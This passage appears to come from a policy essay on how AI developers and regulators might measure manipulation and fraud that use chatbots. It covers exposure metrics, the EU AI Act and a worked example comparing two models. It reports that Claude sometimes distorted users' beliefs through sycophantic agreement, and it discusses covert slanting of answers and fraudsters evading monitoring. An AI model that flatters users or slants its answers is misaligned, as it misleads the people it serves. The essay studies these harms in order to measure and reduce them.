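Rare events cause a bigger problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and that the labelling model catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. In a million conversations it would flag 900 real cases and 4,995 false ones, so the developer would report a rate of 0.59%, almost six times the true one. If real manipulation doubled, the reported rate would rise by only 15%. People could correct much of this error by checking a sample of the flagged conversations,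 provided that the developer's privacy rules let anyone read them.

The longest relationships matter most when measuring contact per person. If 99 people each have one manipulative conversation and one person has 200, the average is about three, although nobody had three. A developer should therefore report the contact of the most heavily exposed 1% as well as the average.

Concentration is vulnerable people's share of manipulative contact divided by their share of users. It equals 1 when the two shares are the same. If 5% of users are vulnerable and they receive 30% of the manipulative contact, it equals 6.

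Of these metrics, only losses depend on whether the manipulation worked. The others measure contact, so a developer would still need experiments to estimate how often manipulation succeeds at a given amount of contact.

### What a developer can see in its own logs

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Anthropic and two outside institutions, is the largest public attempt at measurements like these. The team used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 by "disempowerment potential". This means the risk that a conversation would lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. It is broader than manipulation, because the model needn't be pursuing any aim. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by eagerly agreeing with what they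 already thought.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs and about 300,000 with signs of severe vulnerability. Disempowerment potential was generally more common in conversations with stronger signs of vulnerability, so a rough version of the concentration metric can already be measured.

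The rates also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. If a company attracted many more programmers, its overall rate would fall even though its other users were no safer. Reporting a separate rate for each subject would avoid this problem.

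Two features of the method limit what it can reveal about fraud. The researchers analysed each transcript separately to protect privacy, so someone who came back every evening for two months would look like sixty unrelated people. Because they were studying harm to users, they also screened out conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, which would remove a scammer's conversations.

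Developers can use measurements like these to change a model. When Anthropic examined chats in which people asked for guidance, it found sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships. It then trained newer models on the situations that had produced it, and the rate in relationship guidance halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A test before release could have found the same fault, but the usage data showed where it affected the most people.

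### Political use before the midterms

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 American conversations from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. People asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%, and made requests that broke Anthropic's election rules in about 0.002%.

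These percentages describe what users brought up, so they set a rough upper limit on the opportunities for political persuasion. They don't measure how often Claude tried to change anyone's mind. The smallest figure, 0.002% of 250,000, is only five conversations, so the true rate could easily be a third of that or more than double it.

The date of the sample mattered too. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations on Election Day touched on politics. More than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share six weeks earlier. People were also much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures, where they may know little about the choices. A company that wanted to sway votes would have its best chance in those races on that day, which a September average would not show.

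Other sources give different figures. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that the political scientist Jonathan Nagler found that 5% to 18% of queries were political in data from Grok and in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. It also cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. That is more than 20 million people. The share of people who ask about a subject is a better measure of reach than the share of conversations, because someone who uses a chatbot daily may ask about the election only once. A subject can therefore take up half a percent of conversations and still reach a large number of people.

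### Banned accounts, platform counts and complaints

Developers' reports on banned accounts describe real manipulators but rarely count the people affected. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian scam network it banned in 2026 after a lead from WhatsApp. It found evidence of hundreds of victims losing thousands of dollars but couldn't give a total for victims or losses, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Neither company could have seen the whole fraud alone, because OpenAI had the drafts, WhatsApp had the accounts that sent them, and banks had the payments.

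OpenAI also rates how far covert political campaigns spread. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate false front, a supposed expert community in Israel, that seems to have reached "relatively small audiences". In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a more successful Russian operation in Latin America. OpenAI rated this operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

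A useful metric would record how far a campaign spread separately from what the model contributed, because a campaign can rate highly for spread even if AI didn't do the persuading. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign content. They also ran a fake research centre, and much of what it published was original work by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Some of the evidence of success comes from the operators' own reports, and they had an obvious reason to impress their superior.

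Messaging services publish counts of the accounts they remove. WhatsApp said it had taken down more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. That figure conveys the scale of the problem but not how many people the accounts reached, because one may have messaged nobody and another thousands. A higher count next year could mean more fraud or better detection.

The FBI's complaint figures record money that people actually lost, but victims rarely know whether a model wrote the messages, let alone which one. This makes confirmed losses per million users, the metric closest to harm, also the hardest to obtain. To calculate it, investigators would have to match complaints with account records from a messaging service and a developer, and no public source does this routinely.

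### What European law asks for

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company can break the rule without meaning to distort anyone's behaviour if its system has that effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

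A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again where significant harm results or is likely. It doesn't list loneliness or bereavement, so a lonely person with large savings, the ideal target for romance-baiting, might have to rely on the general ban on manipulation.

Neither ban depends on how persuasive a model is in a test. Article 5 could cover a mediocre chatbot that persuades people to hand over their savings, but it would not cover a highly persuasive model that harms nobody. According to the Act's preamble, the harm may accumulate over time, which makes persistence relevant.

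Capability matters more in the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its number of registered users. Reach can therefore bring a model under these duties, although leading models will usually be covered already because of their training computation.

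Developers of these models have to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, and describes it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

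The code covers both kinds of evidence. Signatories define risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add other measures. They must also consider the number of users and the vulnerability of particular groups as possible sources of risk, and monitor models after release. Suggested monitoring methods include user feedback and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. But the code requires no particular metric and sets no level of exposure at which a company must act, so a signatory could comply without publishing any of the six figures in the table.

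Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does use reach as a trigger. Once designated by the Commission, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their risks every year, including risks to elections. The law was written for services such as social networks, so it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot counts as a platform or a search engine. Still, it shows that legislators can set a threshold based on audience size without first proving that a service is unusually persuasive.

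### Two models, two rankings

In a hypothetical example, fraudsters use models from two companies. Model A is much more persuasive than Model B, but the fraudsters who use it speak to each person only once, while those who use Model B keep in touch for two months.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a persuasion test (threshold: 12) | 15 | 6 |
| Registered users of the model | 2 million | 40 million |
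| People who engage with a fraudster using it | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Conversations with each of them | 1 | 40 |
| Chance that one conversation leads to a loss | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Average loss per victim | $2,000 | $2,000 |

A ranks as more dangerous on the capability test. It crosses the threshold, so its developer has to add safeguards before release, while B is released without any.

Expected harm is people engaged × chance of success × average loss. For A that is 100,000 × 0.4% × $2,000, or $800,000 from 400 victims. For B it depends on what forty conversations achieve that one doesn't:

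- If the other 39 conversations add nothing, B also produces 400 victims and $800,000 in losses, because its fourfold reach exactly cancels its weaker persuasion.
- If long contact triples the chance of success to 0.3%, B produces 1,200 victims and losses of $2.4 million.
- If every conversation is a fresh and independent chance, 3.9% of people eventually pay (1 − 0.999⁴⁰), and losses reach about $31 million.

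The last assumption is surely too generous to the fraudster, since someone who has refused thirty times will probably refuse again. The first may be too harsh, although the effects of brief, scattered mentions of a policy did not add up in the trial by Velez and colleagues. The middle assumption is good enough for what follows. The ranking depends on persistence, the quantity researchers have measured least.

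Suppose both developers also monitor their models, and each has promised to intervene if losses pass $1 million or if the typical target has had more than 20 conversations. Only B's developer would have to act. The remedies would also differ. Before release, A's developer might train the model to refuse manipulative requests, or check its customers' identities. B's developer would do more good by finding accounts that keep up dozens of long courtships, closing them, and passing the details to messaging services and banks.

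The choice of metric could reverse the ranking again. Losses per million users are $400,000 for A but only $60,000 for B, because B has so many harmless users. A regulator who saw only that figure would target A. Losses per user show how risky a service is for its average user, but they leave out much of the effect of reach, so a regulator also needs total losses.

The capability threshold also correctly identified A as a model that could become very harmful if its use spread. If fraudsters used A to engage 300,000 people instead of 100,000, still with one conversation each, it would do as much harm as B, which monitoring had identified as already very harmful. A developer that relied on monitoring alone would discover A's danger only as its audience grew.

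### Waiting for the damage

The most serious objection to monitoring is that the data arrive after harm has begun. The delay can be long for confirmed losses. Most of the cryptocurrency fraud victims the FBI warned in 2025 hadn't yet realized they were victims.

The other metrics give earlier warning. In the example, B's typical target passes 20 conversations after about a month, and in romance-baiting the large payments come near the end, so a developer that tracked contact per person would have several weeks to act before most of the money moved. The developer could also release the model in stages. If B went first to a representative 1% of its users and fraudsters, about 4,000 people would engage and 12 would lose a total of $24,000, compared with $2.4 million in a full release. Those 12 people would still be harmed, and so few cases might escape notice.

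Early warning doesn't help when a fraud has a single well-placed target, because there is no rising trend to observe, or when a model is open-weight, because nobody can recall it. Only a test before release comes early enough for those risks.

### Watching people to protect them

Measuring concentration requires a company to guess who is lonely, ill or in crisis. Many people would object to that, and a list of vulnerable users would be valuable to any fraudster who stole it. EU data protection law also restricts the use of health information.

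Developers can avoid making such a list by measuring groups. Anthropic's tool, Anthropic Insights, has a model answer fixed questions about each conversation, then reports only totals and descriptions of groups above a minimum size. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes an outside check in which privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 of computing credit to try to identify people from three sets of results. They identified nobody but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

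The safeguards that make the data safe to share also remove most of what researchers would need to study rare victims and prolonged contact with a model. The tool drops any group that is too small, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum size substantially. If a pattern of severe harm affects one conversation in 100,000, a sample of 250,000 will contain two or three examples, which the tool will drop. Each study also uses a fresh random sample, so researchers can't follow anyone over time.

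A developer could partly solve this problem without identifying anyone by calculating how much contact each person has inside its own systems and publishing only the distribution. It could also ask volunteers to share their full histories and answer a survey, although the people most at risk might be the least likely to volunteer. Even then, signs of distress in a conversation are an imperfect guide to vulnerability, because the people scammers most want to target may seem cheerful, financially secure and pleased to have met someone.

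### Fraud that changes platforms

A developer can improve its own figures by driving fraudsters to a competitor. OpenAI noted in October 2025 that it was increasingly banning people who seemed to use several AI models, so many of them already have another model to use. Fraudsters also make contact with victims in different places. One romance-baiting network sought American men in their forties with medical careers by replying to their Facebook posts about golf, while other operations began with text messages, fake job offers or advertisements.

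If exposure through one developer's model halves because scammers have switched to another, nobody is safer. National complaint figures can help detect this because they include losses regardless of which model or messaging service the criminals used. If a developer's numbers fall while complaints keep rising, the fraud has probably moved. Sharing leads, as WhatsApp did with OpenAI, can make switching less useful, because scammers may keep the same phone number or bank account when they change models. Switching also takes time and money, which at least raises the cost of each conversation.

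If fraudsters move to local models, messaging services and banks will have to do the measuring. A bank can count payments to a fraudulent account without knowing who or what wrote the messages.

### Who chooses the numbers

Companies may also prefer metrics that make them look good. They decide which conversations to include, what counts as manipulation and when to publish. An early Anthropic study of emotional conversations openly excluded "extreme usage patterns", which is reasonable in a study of typical use, but those patterns matter most for dependence. User satisfaction would be especially flattering, because Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

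Outside researchers with access to a company's data can ask questions that are less convenient for the company. In spring 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company could review the results only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules, and the teams could publish unwelcome findings. None of the teams studied manipulation. Anthropic also chose the teams, all of which it already knew, and made the final decision about which data to release. The data excluded business customers and anyone who connects their own software to the model, a group that could include the operator of a fake dating service.

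Independent researchers can still make mistakes, and their errors can make a company look worse as well as better. Anthropic warns that if researchers set its tool to identify a problem in every conversation, it will do so even where nothing is wrong, and the results will exaggerate harm. The researchers can't open the conversations to check. They first tested their questions on public chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

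Outsiders can run some audits without access to private data. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't covertly persuade people without putting something persuasive in its answers, so outsiders could send it the same questions every week and look for a change. This would catch a company that began slanting its chatbot's answers for everyone, but not one that slanted them only for selected users. It would also miss fraud, because a scammer's instructions to the model never appear in an auditor's conversation.
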